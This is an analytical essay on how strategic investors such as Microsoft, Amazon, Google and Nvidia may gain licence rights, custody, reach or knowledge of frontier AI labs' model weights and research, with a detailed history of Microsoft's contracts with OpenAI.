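# Strategic investors' access to AI model weights and research as a security exposure

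## What an AI lab has to protect, and why its investors are also its suppliers and rivals

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, are frontier AI labs, which train the most capable AI models and sell access to them. Their large outside shareholders include Microsoft, Amazon, Google and the chip maker Nvidia. These shareholders also supply the labs with computers or chips, and the three cloud companies resell the labs' models while developing their own AI. A lab's most valuable property is information, which a thief can copy. A shareholder that hosts the lab's models or has a right to its research may hold some of that information too, which could give thieves another place to steal it from. But the big cloud companies have long experience defending computers, and a young lab may be safer with their help than without it.

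### What there is to steal

An AI model is a very large mathematical function. During training, a lab runs enormous amounts of text, code and images through the function, and software gradually adjusts the numbers inside it, called weights, until the outputs are good. Running the finished model to answer a question is called inference. Training a leading model takes a vast number of chips for weeks or months, while inference on a single copy needs only a small fraction of them. Anyone who has the weights, the software to run them and enough computers can therefore use the model without paying for the training.

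The file holding a model's weights is small relative to what it cost to produce. Labs rarely publish the sizes of their leading models, but a model with one trillion weights, at one byte each, would take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive about the size of a bank card.

A lab cannot recall stolen weights. Copying leaves the original in place, so the lab may not notice the theft. The copy runs on the thief's machines with no connection to the lab, so the lab cannot switch it off, ban its users or read their requests, as it can with a paying customer. A company can change a stolen password, but training a new model would not stop the stolen one from working. Labs train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but this helps little because someone who holds the weights can train the refusals away. A court can order a known holder to delete a copy, which offers some protection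 against a business partner but none against a foreign intelligence service. The loss shrinks only as newer models overtake the stolen one.

Besides weights, a lab has to protect its training data and algorithmic secrets. Training data includes text from the web, but also material that the lab licenses, pays specialists to write or generates with its other models, so a rival would save time and money by obtaining it. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for training and running models, such as how to mix the data, keep a long training run stable or get the same result from half the chips. Employees know these methods, so they can leak through conversation as well as through documents and code. Stolen weights give a rival one model, while the methods would let it build the next several if it also had the chips and engineers.

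Labs also keep models they have not released. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic described one such model, "Model 2", in a risk report in August 2026. An unreleased model may be stronger than anything on sale, and its developer may still be working out whether it is safe to sell.

Contracts between labs and investors draw some of the same distinctions. In its October announcement of a new agreement with OpenAI, Microsoft (2025) defined research as "the confidential methods used in the development of models and systems" and included models meant only for internal use. It put weights, architecture (the layout of the network) and inference code in a separate class with separate rights.

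Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, and it requires no break-in. The imitator sends the stronger model many questions and uses the answers as training data. The result is usually weaker than the original, but anyone who can query a model in bulk can attempt distillation, so a lab has to consider who sees its outputs as well as who sees its weights.

### How a strategic investor differs from other partners

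A venture fund buys shares hoping to sell them for more, so it wants to know how the business is doing, but it has no product of its own that a stolen training method would improve. A customer pays to use the model and sees only its answers. A plain cloud supplier rents out machines that may hold the weights, but its only interest is the rent.

A strategic investor seeks business advantage as well as a financial return. Amazon and Google want customers for their data centres and a popular model to sell through their clouds. Nvidia wants buyers for its chips. Strategic and financial investors can join the same funding round. Verdict lists Amazon, Nvidia and Microsoft among the backers of OpenAI's 2026 fundraising, alongside the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and accounts advised by the asset manager T. Rowe Price. For security purposes, strategic investors differ from financial ones because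 they often have both the technical means to obtain a lab's secrets and a business that could use them.

### Why labs take this money

Labs take strategic investors' money mainly because computing power costs more than venture funds and asset managers have supplied. OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion of that, and Nvidia and the Japanese group SoftBank put in $30 billion each. The remaining $12 billion or so came from everyone else, including Microsoft, venture firms, asset managers and individuals, who supplied some $3 billion. Amazon made $35 billion of its investment conditional on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. As part of the deal, OpenAI also undertook to use two gigawatts of computing capacity (the industry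 measures data centres by the electricity they draw).

Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion on compute and infrastructure, with about $69.8 billion due in the twelve months after September. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) and *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) both cite the total from the company's amended stock-market filing of 2 November 2026. In the third quarter, compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic $9.9 billion, about 58% of its $17.0 billion revenue.

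Anthropic was not short of cash. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the October version of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the company still had $131 billion of the about $141 billion it had raised. The investors' money seems to serve less to pay past bills than to back commitments that run well into the 2030s, since a supplier about to build data centres for one tenant wants some assurance that the tenant can pay.

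Ordinary investors may matter more from now on. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, at an offer price of $83. The sale raised $81.3 billion, and CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* describes it as the largest initial public offering in history. That would more than cover the next year's compute commitments, but it is only about 9% of the full $895.4 billion. Anthropic also turned to its suppliers. Chip and cloud companies agreed to buy another $26 billion of stock privately, with Google and Nvidia taking $10 billion each and Microsoft among the other buyers, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026).

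The labs spend much of this money on computing from the same investors. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI generated $10 billion of revenue for Microsoft in the quarter that ended on 30 September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total. When Microsoft took its present stake in OpenAI, it announced that OpenAI had contracted to buy a further $250 billion of Azure cloud services.

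### Who owns what

In October 2025, Microsoft owned roughly 27% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $135 billion. That percentage counts all the shares that employees, investors and the OpenAI Foundation would own after conversion. When the two companies revised their agreement in April 2026, Microsoft kept its 27% stake and its licence to OpenAI's technology, but the licence is no longer exclusive, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology*.

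That figure is slightly uncertain, because a funding round as large as the one OpenAI had just closed normally reduces the stake of any shareholder who doesn't buy enough of it to keep up. An unconfirmed shareholder table that circulated online that month, partly reproduced in LongPort's *Leaked OpenAI Equity Structure*, lists Microsoft at 26.79%, SoftBank at 11.66%, Amazon at 4.66% and Nvidia at 3.47%. If the table is genuine, Microsoft still held about 27% after the round.

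The figures for Anthropic are firmer because Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, takes them from the final prospectus, the document a company must give investors when it lists. Amazon holds 14.6% and Google 13.4%, worth about $161 billion and $147 billion at the offer price of $83 a share. Two days earlier, the press reported slightly higher stakes of 14.7% and 13.7%, based on a preliminary filing that assumed a price of $74. Google's $10 billion bought fewer shares at the higher price.

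Both companies' stakes could still change. Amazon also holds notes, which are loans it can convert into shares, and converting them all would raise its stake to 23.6%. Fortune (2026) found in court documents that Google's contract capped its stake at 15%. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) explains that the agreement for Google's latest purchase allows for fewer shares if the full amount would cross an ownership threshold.

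Microsoft and Nvidia later committed $5 billion and $10 billion to Anthropic, in late 2025. The sizes of their stakes are harder to determine. Nvidia's further $10 billion in November 2026 bought a little under 1% of the company at the offer price, and its earlier investment will have bought a larger share per dollar because Anthropic was worth much less then. Three of the four companies therefore have money in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Google is not among OpenAI's reported backers, but it has its own leading lab, Google DeepMind.

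All of Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic are Class N shares. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before the listing, these carry the same economic rights as the Class A shares on public sale but no votes, except where the law requires them. Their holders are "primarily strategic business partners", and the shares generally become ordinary voting stock when a partner sells them to an unrelated buyer. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body of trustees with no financial stake, generally has the power to elect a majority of the board.

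Without a vote, Amazon cannot use its 14.6% stake to remove directors who refuse to share research. But the lack of a vote does not limit what Amazon can access as the owner of the machines, or what Anthropic has agreed by contract to give it.

### What Anthropic owes its three clouds

The filing of 2 November also gives the minimum that Anthropic must spend with each cloud company, whether or not it uses the capacity. Sean adds the three up to $276.2 billion, about 31% of all its compute and infrastructure commitments. Here are the minimums beside the other roles that each company plays:

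| Company | Stake in Anthropic | Minimum Anthropic must spend | Sells Claude through its cloud | Rival AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | 13.4% | $121.3 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 | Yes | Gemini models |
| Amazon | 14.6% | $110.0 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 | Yes | Nova models |
| Microsoft | $5 billion committed in 2025, plus shares bought in November 2026 | $44.9 billion, November 2026 to June 2033 | Yes | Free to develop its own advanced AI; owns about 27% of OpenAI |

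Lichtenberg reports that the final prospectus repeats the Google and Amazon minimums. The Microsoft figure comes from Sean's account of the earlier filing. Anthropic's spending could exceed any of these figures. It expects to buy another $125 billion to $150 billion of Google's own AI chips, known as TPUs, between 2028 and 2031, which the table of obligations doesn't include.

Set against the investments, the sums are lopsided. Amazon has put about $18 billion into Anthropic and has a promise of at least $110 billion in return. Google has put in about $33 billion, counting the latest purchase, against at least $121.3 billion. (This is revenue and not profit, since both companies first have to build and power the data centres.)

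The cancellation terms may matter as much for security as the amounts. Anthropic can leave the Amazon contract only if Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. It can leave Microsoft's only for a breach by Microsoft, or for blocks of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it pays the difference. So a lab that distrusted one of its hosts but couldn't prove a breach could move its models elsewhere, but it would keep paying for machines it no longer used.

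Anthropic also depends on cloud companies for sales. Between January and September 2026, about 44% of its revenue came from customers who bought Claude through a cloud company's marketplace, up from 11% in 2023, Lichtenberg reports. The cloud companies keep a fee on these sales and can see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms on their platforms. In its prospectus, Anthropic describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as companies that "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", and warns that they may learn things about its operations that help their own competing products.

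One company may be a lab's investor, cloud provider, distributor and competitor, and each role creates a different exposure. An investor may be able to ask for reports and meetings. A cloud provider has the lab's models running on its machines. A distributor handles sales, and perhaps the traffic between the model and its users. A competitor employs engineers who would know how to use anything they learned. What can the company obtain through each role, under the contracts and in practice, and how much does that raise the chance that weights or methods reach someone the lab would never have given them to? Ownership also gives an investor a reason to protect the weights and methods. Amazon has $161 billion of Anthropic stock at the offer price, and the stock would probably lose much of its value if anyone with enough chips could run a stolen copy of Claude.

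## What counts as access: rights, custody, reach and knowledge

"Access" can mean very different things in writing about labs and their investors. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over information about their partnerships. The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) describes the cloud companies' access to labs' research, model outputs and financial results. Seeing a lab's revenue every week does not let a company run the lab's model, and a company that stores the model on its machines may have no right to look at it.

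The table distinguishes six kinds of access by how close each brings an investor to a usable copy of the weights, meaning one the investor could run on its own computers without the lab's help.

| Kind of access | What the investor holds | Further step to a usable copy | Harm possible without one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Licence right | A contractual right to use the lab's models or methods | The lab delivers the weights, or a court orders it to | The investor uses licensed methods in rival products |
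| Custody | A copy on its own machines, encrypted or not | Someone decrypts the stored copy, or captures the weights while the model runs | The investor can interrupt the lab's service |
| Reach | The practical ability to get a usable copy, permitted or not | Someone decides to use that ability | The lab has to trust or watch everyone who has it |
| Knowledge | Documents, code and what its staff remember of the lab's methods | Nothing short of theft yields the lab's own weights, but the investor can train a new model | A rival model improves sooner and more cheaply |
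| Early use | Answers from a model that the public cannot yet use | A break-in (training on the answers gives only an imitation) | The investor gets a head start on products, or someone misuses abilities that the lab is still testing |
| Information rights and influence | Reports, notices, meetings or an observer's seat on the board | A new agreement, or a theft that the information helps someone plan | The investor times its own launches to suit, or presses the lab to change its plans |

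A licence right depends on a contract, custody depends on where the files are, and reach depends on what particular people could do with them. A company can have any one of these without the other two. An investor may sign a licence and never receive the files. A cloud company may store the files under a contract that forbids it to open them. An investor's engineer working inside the lab may have an account that can copy weights from the lab's machines, which gives the investor reach without custody.

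Reach is the hardest of the six to establish, because it isn't written in a contract. It also varies with who is trying. A technician acting alone would have to get past colleagues, locks and alarms, whereas a group backed by senior managers might be able to switch the alarms off. So the claim that "Amazon" or "Google" could reach a lab's weights is incomplete without details of which employees could do it, how many would have to cooperate, how long the copying would take and whether the lab would notice.

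An investor can also learn a good deal without access to the weights. FTC staff found at least one partnership in which the lab effectively could not release a new model itself before launching it on its partner's cloud. The cloud company's engineers would presumably need to use such a model for a while before launch to prepare it for customers. Microsoft could attend OpenAI's board meetings as a non-voting observer until it gave up the seat in 2024, but a company spokesperson said it would still receive information from OpenAI.

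An investor may not need a contract to have influence, because people tend to listen to a company of Amazon's size whether or not it has seen the weights. Amazon's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, yet its chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns about one of Anthropic's models before a crackdown by the Trump administration, according to The Information's *Amazon’s Jassy Raised Concerns About Anthropic Model Before Trump Crackdown*.

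### GPT-4 and Claude in early 2024

In *Anthropic's Antitrust Advantage*, the technology news site The Information reported that Microsoft had access to the weights of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, while Google and Amazon did not get access to those of Anthropic's models. The article appeared the week after the FTC opened its inquiry on 25 January 2024, so the arrangements it describes are nearly three years old.

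The claim about Microsoft came from one unnamed person, who thought the weights would let Microsoft recreate much of the software OpenAI had been building. Microsoft could do that only if it could get the weights in usable form, so the claim implies reach. Microsoft very probably had custody too, since it was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider at the time. By its own account, it also had extensive licence rights. In November 2023, soon after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that if OpenAI disappeared tomorrow, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation".

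"Recreate" may be a little strong. With the weights, Microsoft could have run GPT-4, adapted it and built products on it, but it would also have needed OpenAI's methods to train a successor the same way.

The Information's reporting on Anthropic relied on two unnamed people "familiar with the agreement". Such people are good sources on what a contract grants, but much less reliable on what a technician in a data centre could do. Amazon had announced in October 2023 that Anthropic would train and deploy its future models on Amazon's cloud, using Amazon's chips. A machine needs a model's weights to run it, so Amazon would have custody of future Claude models whatever its rights were.

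The statement that Amazon did not get access was therefore probably true of its rights, but it did not cover Amazon's reach. Similarly, a bank that rents out safe-deposit boxes has no right to their contents, so its customers can honestly say that the bank does not get access. But a bank employee with a drill could still open a box, and the customers' statement does not cover how long that would take.

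Custody does not imply reach either. A lab can encrypt its files, limit who may log in to the machines and watch for large transfers out of the building, but people dispute how well these measures work against the company that owns the building. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, an essay about the company's published safety policy, argues that Anthropic is unlikely to withstand corporate espionage teams at the companies that host its weights. That claim is about reach, so a contract that denies those companies access would not refute it.

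Since 2024, Microsoft has revised its agreement with OpenAI and has also invested in Anthropic. Anthropic had to attach some of its contracts to its stock-market filing, so they are now public. They include an investors' rights agreement and financing agreements with Amazon's cloud business, Google and the chip company Broadcom. But large parts of the commercial agreements are blacked out, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). US rules let a company leave out details that it treats as confidential and that are not material (important to investors). The known omissions are mostly commercial terms, such as chip prices and revenue targets, but the published versions are not enough to rule out an investor's right to the weights.

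### Harder cases

If a lab stores an encrypted backup of a model in an investor's data centre and keeps the key, the investor has custody, because the file is on its machines, but almost no reach, because its staff cannot read the file. If the lab then starts running the model there, the investor's reach may grow a great deal, even though its custody and contract have not changed. Ordinary chips compute on unencrypted numbers, so the weights have to be readable somewhere in the machine while the model answers questions, though some hardware can protect them at that stage, within limits.

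A licence could also entitle an investor to the weights only if the lab fails. Buyers of business software sometimes make a similar arrangement, in which a neutral agent keeps the source code and releases it if the supplier goes bankrupt. Until the lab fails, the investor has no copy and cannot use its right to one. The agent, however, keeps the weights from the day the parties sign, so they can be stolen from one more place.

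The case is different if the investor also hosts the lab, because the weights would already be on its machines. Only the condition in the contract and the lab's technical protections would then keep the investor from using them. Both might be weak by then, since a failing lab could have lost the security staff who would otherwise supervise a handover. Nadella's remark about OpenAI disappearing described rights that Microsoft already had, although it sounds like this kind of conditional licence. He added that Microsoft had the people, computers and data to use those rights.

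An investor that sells a model does not necessarily host it. A cloud company can take the order, pass the customer's requests to the lab's machines and send the bill. It would have no custody of the weights, though it would learn how much each customer spends and might see the model's answers if they passed through its systems. All three big clouds sell Claude, but this is only weak evidence about who stores it. In a May 2026 statement published by GIC (2026), Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, Anthropic called Amazon's cloud business its "primary cloud provider and training partner". That is better evidence of custody, since the machines that train a model have to hold its weights.

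An engineer from the investor who spends a year inside the lab, reads the training code and goes home without any files has only knowledge. Nobody can memorise a trillion weights, and running the code again would take the lab's data and a vast number of chips. But the engineer may remember which methods worked and which expensive experiments failed, and could pass on the most useful parts in a short conversation. A search of the engineer's laptop would find none of this. At least one company in the FTC inquiry described embedded employees as "the primary vehicle" for transferring information about technology and intellectual property.

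A right to train on a model's outputs is the most awkward case for these definitions. It is a licence right that gives the investor neither custody of the lab's weights nor reach to them. Yet an investor that uses it gets its own model, which it can run anywhere. The new model has different weights, so it doesn't count as a copy, but it may be nearly as good for some purposes.

FTC staff found that at least one cloud company had access to its partner's outputs and planned to train its own models on them. The company wrote internally that this could "accelerate our development efforts". Companies also grant such permission outside investment deals. The Information (2026) reported in March that Apple, a customer of Google rather than an investor, can distil Google's big Gemini model. A lab assessing what it has given away should therefore count the models that others may build from its outputs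 as well as the copies of its weights.

### What a lab can take back

A licence can expire, or the parties can renegotiate it. Under terms Microsoft and OpenAI agreed in October 2025, for example, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030 at the latest. Microsoft may then have to stop using some documents and code, but its engineers will still know what was in them.

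A lab can also withdraw custody by moving its models to other machines and having the host delete the copies. If every stored copy is encrypted and the lab destroys the only key, even forgotten backups become useless. Moving the models and closing accounts also cuts off the host's reach, but only from that day on. If someone at the host had already copied the weights in readable form, none of these measures would affect that copy.

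Early use is similarly hard to undo. The lab can switch off the investor's connection to an unreleased model, but the investor keeps the answers it collected and any model it trained on them. A contract could require the investor to delete both, but the lab would struggle to verify the deletion. Information rights are easier to undo in practice because most of the information goes out of date, and a rival gains little from, for example, a lab's two-year-old earnings forecast.

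Knowledge is the only kind of access an investor cannot give back. A contract can require the investor to return documents and keep certain engineers off competing projects for a time, but those engineers still know what they learned and may use it without noticing. Labs have the same problem with their own staff. Rijo reports that Anthropic is creating a class of employee stock that disappears if the holder goes to work for a rival. The shares carry votes on a few matters and no economic rights, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). An employee who leaves for a competitor therefore loses those votes but still knows what they learned about training Claude.

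Knowledge goes out of date as labs publish some methods and rivals work out others. That limits the harm, but I would not rely on it too heavily, because by the time a method is common knowledge, an investor may have used it in its own model and built several more models on that one.

A lab should therefore be warier of letting an investor's engineers read its training code than of granting a licence with an end date, even if the licence looks far more generous. The exception is a licence that gives the investor unencrypted weights. The investor can then make unlimited copies, and the lab has to rely on it to protect them from theft during the licence and to find and delete them all when the licence ends.

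## Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and methods

Microsoft's agreements with OpenAI include a time-limited licence, rights to the model weights and a right to place employees inside the lab. They are the fullest known example of what an investor can get from a leading lab by contract. Much of the detail became public because Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued both companies, alleging that OpenAI had abandoned its non-profit mission. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, and the jury sided with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. The record is partial because Musk's side filed many of the exhibits to support his claims, but it includes a contract, internal emails and sworn testimony.

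### From a commercial licence to "know-how"

In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, with an option on a second billion. In return, Microsoft got exclusive cloud computing rights and a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology, according to GeekWire, a technology news site that reviewed more than 200 of the court documents. OpenAI publicly described the licence more narrowly, saying it would cover "some of our pre-AGI technologies", meaning those that came before artificial general intelligence (AGI). The 36-page contract defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026).

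The AGI condition was meant to end Microsoft's rights when OpenAI's technology became most powerful, but that point may have been far off. The companies' 2023 agreement defined AGI as systems that could generate all the profit owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion, according to a December 2024 report by The Information quoted in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026).

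Microsoft agreed to invest up to $2 billion more in 2021 and another $10 billion in 2023. By then it was getting more than finished models. Satya Nadella testified in May 2026 that Microsoft had received OpenAI's "know-how" and an "exclusive" licence to use and sell its technology (Piedmont Exedra, 2026). OpenAI could still sell the technology itself. Microsoft also obtained the right to embed 20 full-time employees at OpenAI, and in future it may embed one for every ten people OpenAI employs. If OpenAI had 5,000 employees, Microsoft could send 500 engineers, who could take home far more knowledge than 20. Piedmont Exedra does not report which systems the embedded employees may use or how many Microsoft has sent.

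Nadella also explained in his testimony why Microsoft wanted this. It could not afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for its own researchers, so it was "outsourcing essentially a lot of the core IP [intellectual property] development", as quoted by GeekWire. Nadella wanted access to what OpenAI produced, and he wanted Microsoft to keep building its own expertise. In an internal email from April 2022, he wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had relied on the young Microsoft for the operating system of its personal computers, and Microsoft went on to dominate the market. A licence to finished models would not have protected Microsoft from the same outcome, because Microsoft would still have depended on OpenAI for the next model.

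The 2019 deal also let Microsoft approve or block "Major Decisions", including mergers and changes to OpenAI's structure. Investors voted in proportion to their contributions, and Microsoft had contributed 85%, so it had an effective veto. Nadella testified that the agreements gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's intellectual property but not control of the company (Waters, 2026, *Nadella’s Courtroom Defense Highlights Microsoft’s Deep Stake in OpenAI Amid Musk Lawsuit*). That fairly describes OpenAI's daily work, but the veto mattered a great deal in 2025, when OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit). A large investment led by SoftBank depended on the change, which required Microsoft's agreement.

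Microsoft and OpenAI announced new terms in October 2025, on the day OpenAI's conversion closed. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's new cloud computing, and its rights to OpenAI's models were extended and would continue after AGI. Microsoft's veto over the conversion probably helped it get those rights. An investor that cannot demand a lab's secrets outright may still obtain them later, when the lab needs its consent for something else.

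### The October 2025 research clause

Microsoft filed the October announcement with the US securities regulator the following day, as an exhibit to a report for its shareholders. The announcement is the two companies' summary of their contract, so the contract itself may define some terms more precisely.

Under the terms Microsoft announced, its rights to OpenAI's models and products run through 2032 and now cover models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". The companies did not define those guardrails. Previously, OpenAI's board could have ended Microsoft's access to future models by declaring AGI. An independent panel of experts must now verify any such declaration.

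Microsoft's rights to research, meaning OpenAI's confidential methods and internal models, end sooner. They last through 2030 or until the panel verifies AGI, whichever comes first.

The companies excluded from their definition of research model architecture, weights, inference code, fine-tuning code (used to adapt a model that has already been trained) and anything to do with data-centre hardware and software. Microsoft "retains" its rights to all of these, and the earlier cut-off does not apply to them. If the panel verified AGI in 2028, for example, Microsoft would lose its right to learn how OpenAI trains its models, but it would still have rights to the weights of OpenAI's products and to the code for running and adapting them. These rights presumably last through 2032, like the rights to the models they belong to, although the companies gave no separate date.

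It is harder to tell which rights cover unreleased models. A model that OpenAI keeps for its own researchers counts as research, but model weights do not. The list of exclusions opens with "Beyond that", which suggests that internal models count fully as research and that the exclusions apply to everything else. If so, OpenAI can shorten Microsoft's rights to a model by keeping it internal and lengthen them by turning it into a product. The commentator Glenn Lockwood also finds the distinction between research and non-research unclear.

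The companies did not mention training data or the code for pretraining, the long first stage of training in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Since they listed fine-tuning code but not pretraining code, pretraining code probably counts as a confidential method. That would make commercial sense, because pretraining code would help Microsoft build a successor, while fine-tuning code mainly helps it adapt a model it already has.

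Until its research rights end, Microsoft can access almost all of OpenAI's intellectual property. In November 2025, when asked on the Dwarkesh Podcast about OpenAI's programme to design its own chips, Nadella said Microsoft had access to "all of it." The interviewer asked whether OpenAI's consumer hardware was the only intellectual property Microsoft did not have, and Nadella answered, "That's it." The October terms exclude consumer hardware and contain no other exclusion of that kind. Nadella added that Microsoft had also given OpenAI a good deal of its own intellectual property to help it get started.

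The October terms also allow Microsoft to use OpenAI's intellectual property to pursue AGI itself, alone or with other companies. If it does so before anyone has declared AGI, its models must stay under certain limits on computing power. The companies described those limits as significantly larger than the systems then used to train leading models, so the limits would have constrained Microsoft very little in 2025. The companies did not announce whether Microsoft's partners could see OpenAI's methods too. Partner access may matter more to the spread of secrets than the 2030 date, since it affects how many companies could learn them before then.

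### What changed in April 2026

On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement with Microsoft. Microsoft still has a licence to OpenAI's intellectual property "for models and products through 2032", but the licence is now non-exclusive, and OpenAI can offer all its products through any cloud company. Microsoft published the same terms.

The press described this as a loosening of the partnership, which is accurate in commercial terms. Microsoft lost an advantage over its competitors, but the companies did not mention any loss of access. OpenAI became free to license the same technology to others, so more companies could gain rights to it.

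Neither company mentioned research rights, internal models or the expert panel. The announcement says OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft will continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Willison takes this phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer exists, and heise online's *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen their billion-dollar partnership* also reports that the companies removed it. (heise online describes the clause as Microsoft's right to terminate the agreement, whereas the court filings describe it as a way for OpenAI to cut Microsoft off.) But the phrase applies to the payments, so the companies could have removed AGI from the payment terms and kept it as the point at which Microsoft's research rights end.

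| | Before October 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Released models and products | Exclusive licence that AGI would cut off | Licence through 2032, including models after AGI; exclusive until AGI | Licence through 2032, non-exclusive |
| Confidential methods | "Know-how" and embedded staff | Rights through 2030 or until verified AGI, whichever is first | Not mentioned |
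| Models for internal use only | Accounts differ | Apparently the same as confidential methods | Not mentioned |
| Who decides that AGI has arrived | OpenAI's board, with a profit test from 2023 | OpenAI, subject to an expert panel | Not mentioned |

Microsoft appears to have kept its research rights after the April amendment. In a joint statement with Microsoft two months earlier, OpenAI (2026) affirmed that the October terms had not changed, yet it also described Microsoft's licence as covering "OpenAI models and products", with no mention of research. The companies evidently use that phrase even when the research rights are in force. An amendment also normally leaves in place whatever it does not change. Two weeks after the April announcement, Piedmont Exedra, in its account of Nadella's testimony, still wrote that Microsoft "is entitled" to embed one employee for every ten.

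Microsoft therefore probably still had rights to OpenAI's methods after April. It is much less certain whether AGI could still end those rights early. If it could, OpenAI could withhold the methods behind its most powerful systems as soon as the panel verified the systems as AGI. Otherwise, Microsoft would be entitled to those methods through 2030, however capable the systems became.

### Could Microsoft have carried on without OpenAI?

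On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Nadella (2023), in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*, assured customers that Microsoft had "full access to everything we need to deliver on our innovation agenda". He went further days later in an interview with the journalist Kara Swisher (2023), claiming that if OpenAI disappeared tomorrow, Microsoft could keep serving the product and continue the two companies' joint work alone.

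Nadella did not mention weights, but the first half of his claim makes little sense unless Microsoft had them. To keep serving GPT-4 if OpenAI vanished, Microsoft would have needed a copy on its own machines and any keys required to run it. A right to request the files would have been little use if nobody was left at OpenAI to send them. So if Nadella was correct, Microsoft had both custody of the models it was selling and reach. This fits The Information's report, a few months later, that Microsoft had access to GPT-4's weights.

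Nadella also had a strong reason to sound confident. The American Bazaar reports that, when asked about the remarks at the trial, he said he had been trying to tell customers "that they can count on us". He was calming customers in a crisis, not giving a technical account of who had access to what. The remarks are good evidence about Microsoft's legal rights and fairly good evidence that it had the weights of released models, but they provide little evidence about models that OpenAI was still developing.

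The second half of the claim, that Microsoft could continue the research alone, is harder to believe. That same weekend Microsoft set up a subsidiary to employ Altman and offered jobs to all of OpenAI's staff. GeekWire reports that Microsoft put the cost of absorbing them at roughly $25 billion, almost twice everything it had agreed to invest in OpenAI. It made the offer partly to keep them from joining competitors, which Nadella called the worst outcome. But a company that could do the work with its own people and OpenAI's files would hardly have needed so many of OpenAI's employees. In his 2026 testimony, Nadella described "a massive dependency on OpenAI".

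### Rights on paper and access in practice

By 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI were openly competing. That year Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, to run its AI division. In June, Semafor's *Microsoft’s star AI chief peers into OpenAI’s code, highlighting an unusual rivalry* (2024) reported that Suleyman had been examining the secret algorithms behind models such as GPT-4. People familiar with the deal said Microsoft had access to products OpenAI had launched but not to its most secret research. In practice, Microsoft often saw products long before the public did, because its engineers helped prepare them for release. Some Microsoft engineers also had to know how OpenAI's algorithms worked to build the supercomputers that trained them.

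This account is hard to square with the October 2025 terms, under which Microsoft's rights to research "will remain" until a later date. Microsoft must therefore already have had those rights. The terms may have widened since 2024, or Semafor's sources may have known only part of them. Either way, Microsoft's engineers were learning about OpenAI's methods through the ordinary work of building computers and launching products, in ways no licence clause could fully describe.

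Semafor's reporter thought OpenAI was not too nervous about this, since whatever Microsoft saw would soon be obsolete. OpenAI could also hold back its latest research if relations cooled, and it seems to have done so within a few months. That autumn, Suleyman pressed senior OpenAI staff on a video call to explain how o1 worked. OpenAI had trained o1 to reason through a problem step by step before answering, but had not given Microsoft documentation of how it did this, according to The Information's *Microsoft’s AI Guru Wants Independence From OpenAI*. The article's sources are one person who was on the call and two Microsoft employees who heard about it.

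OpenAI had already released a preview of o1 by then, so Microsoft was entitled to the model even under the narrow version of the contract that Semafor described. But it lacked an explanation of how OpenAI had trained the model. A right to a method is only useful if someone writes the method down and hands it over, and a lab can do that slowly or badly without openly refusing. Weights are different because a host needs the complete file to serve customers. When relations are bad, an investor may therefore have a working copy of a model without knowing how to make the next one.

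In another incident from the same autumn, some OpenAI employees took offence when Microsoft engineers downloaded important OpenAI software without following the agreed protocols, according to Beebom's *Microsoft AI Chief Apparently Yelled at OpenAI Employees* (2024), which summarises a New York Times report. Beebom does not identify the software or suggest that it included weights, and Microsoft may well have had a right to it. But if the account is accurate, the protocols did not physically stop Microsoft's engineers from making a copy, so OpenAI was relying on them to follow the rules and its staff could only object afterwards.

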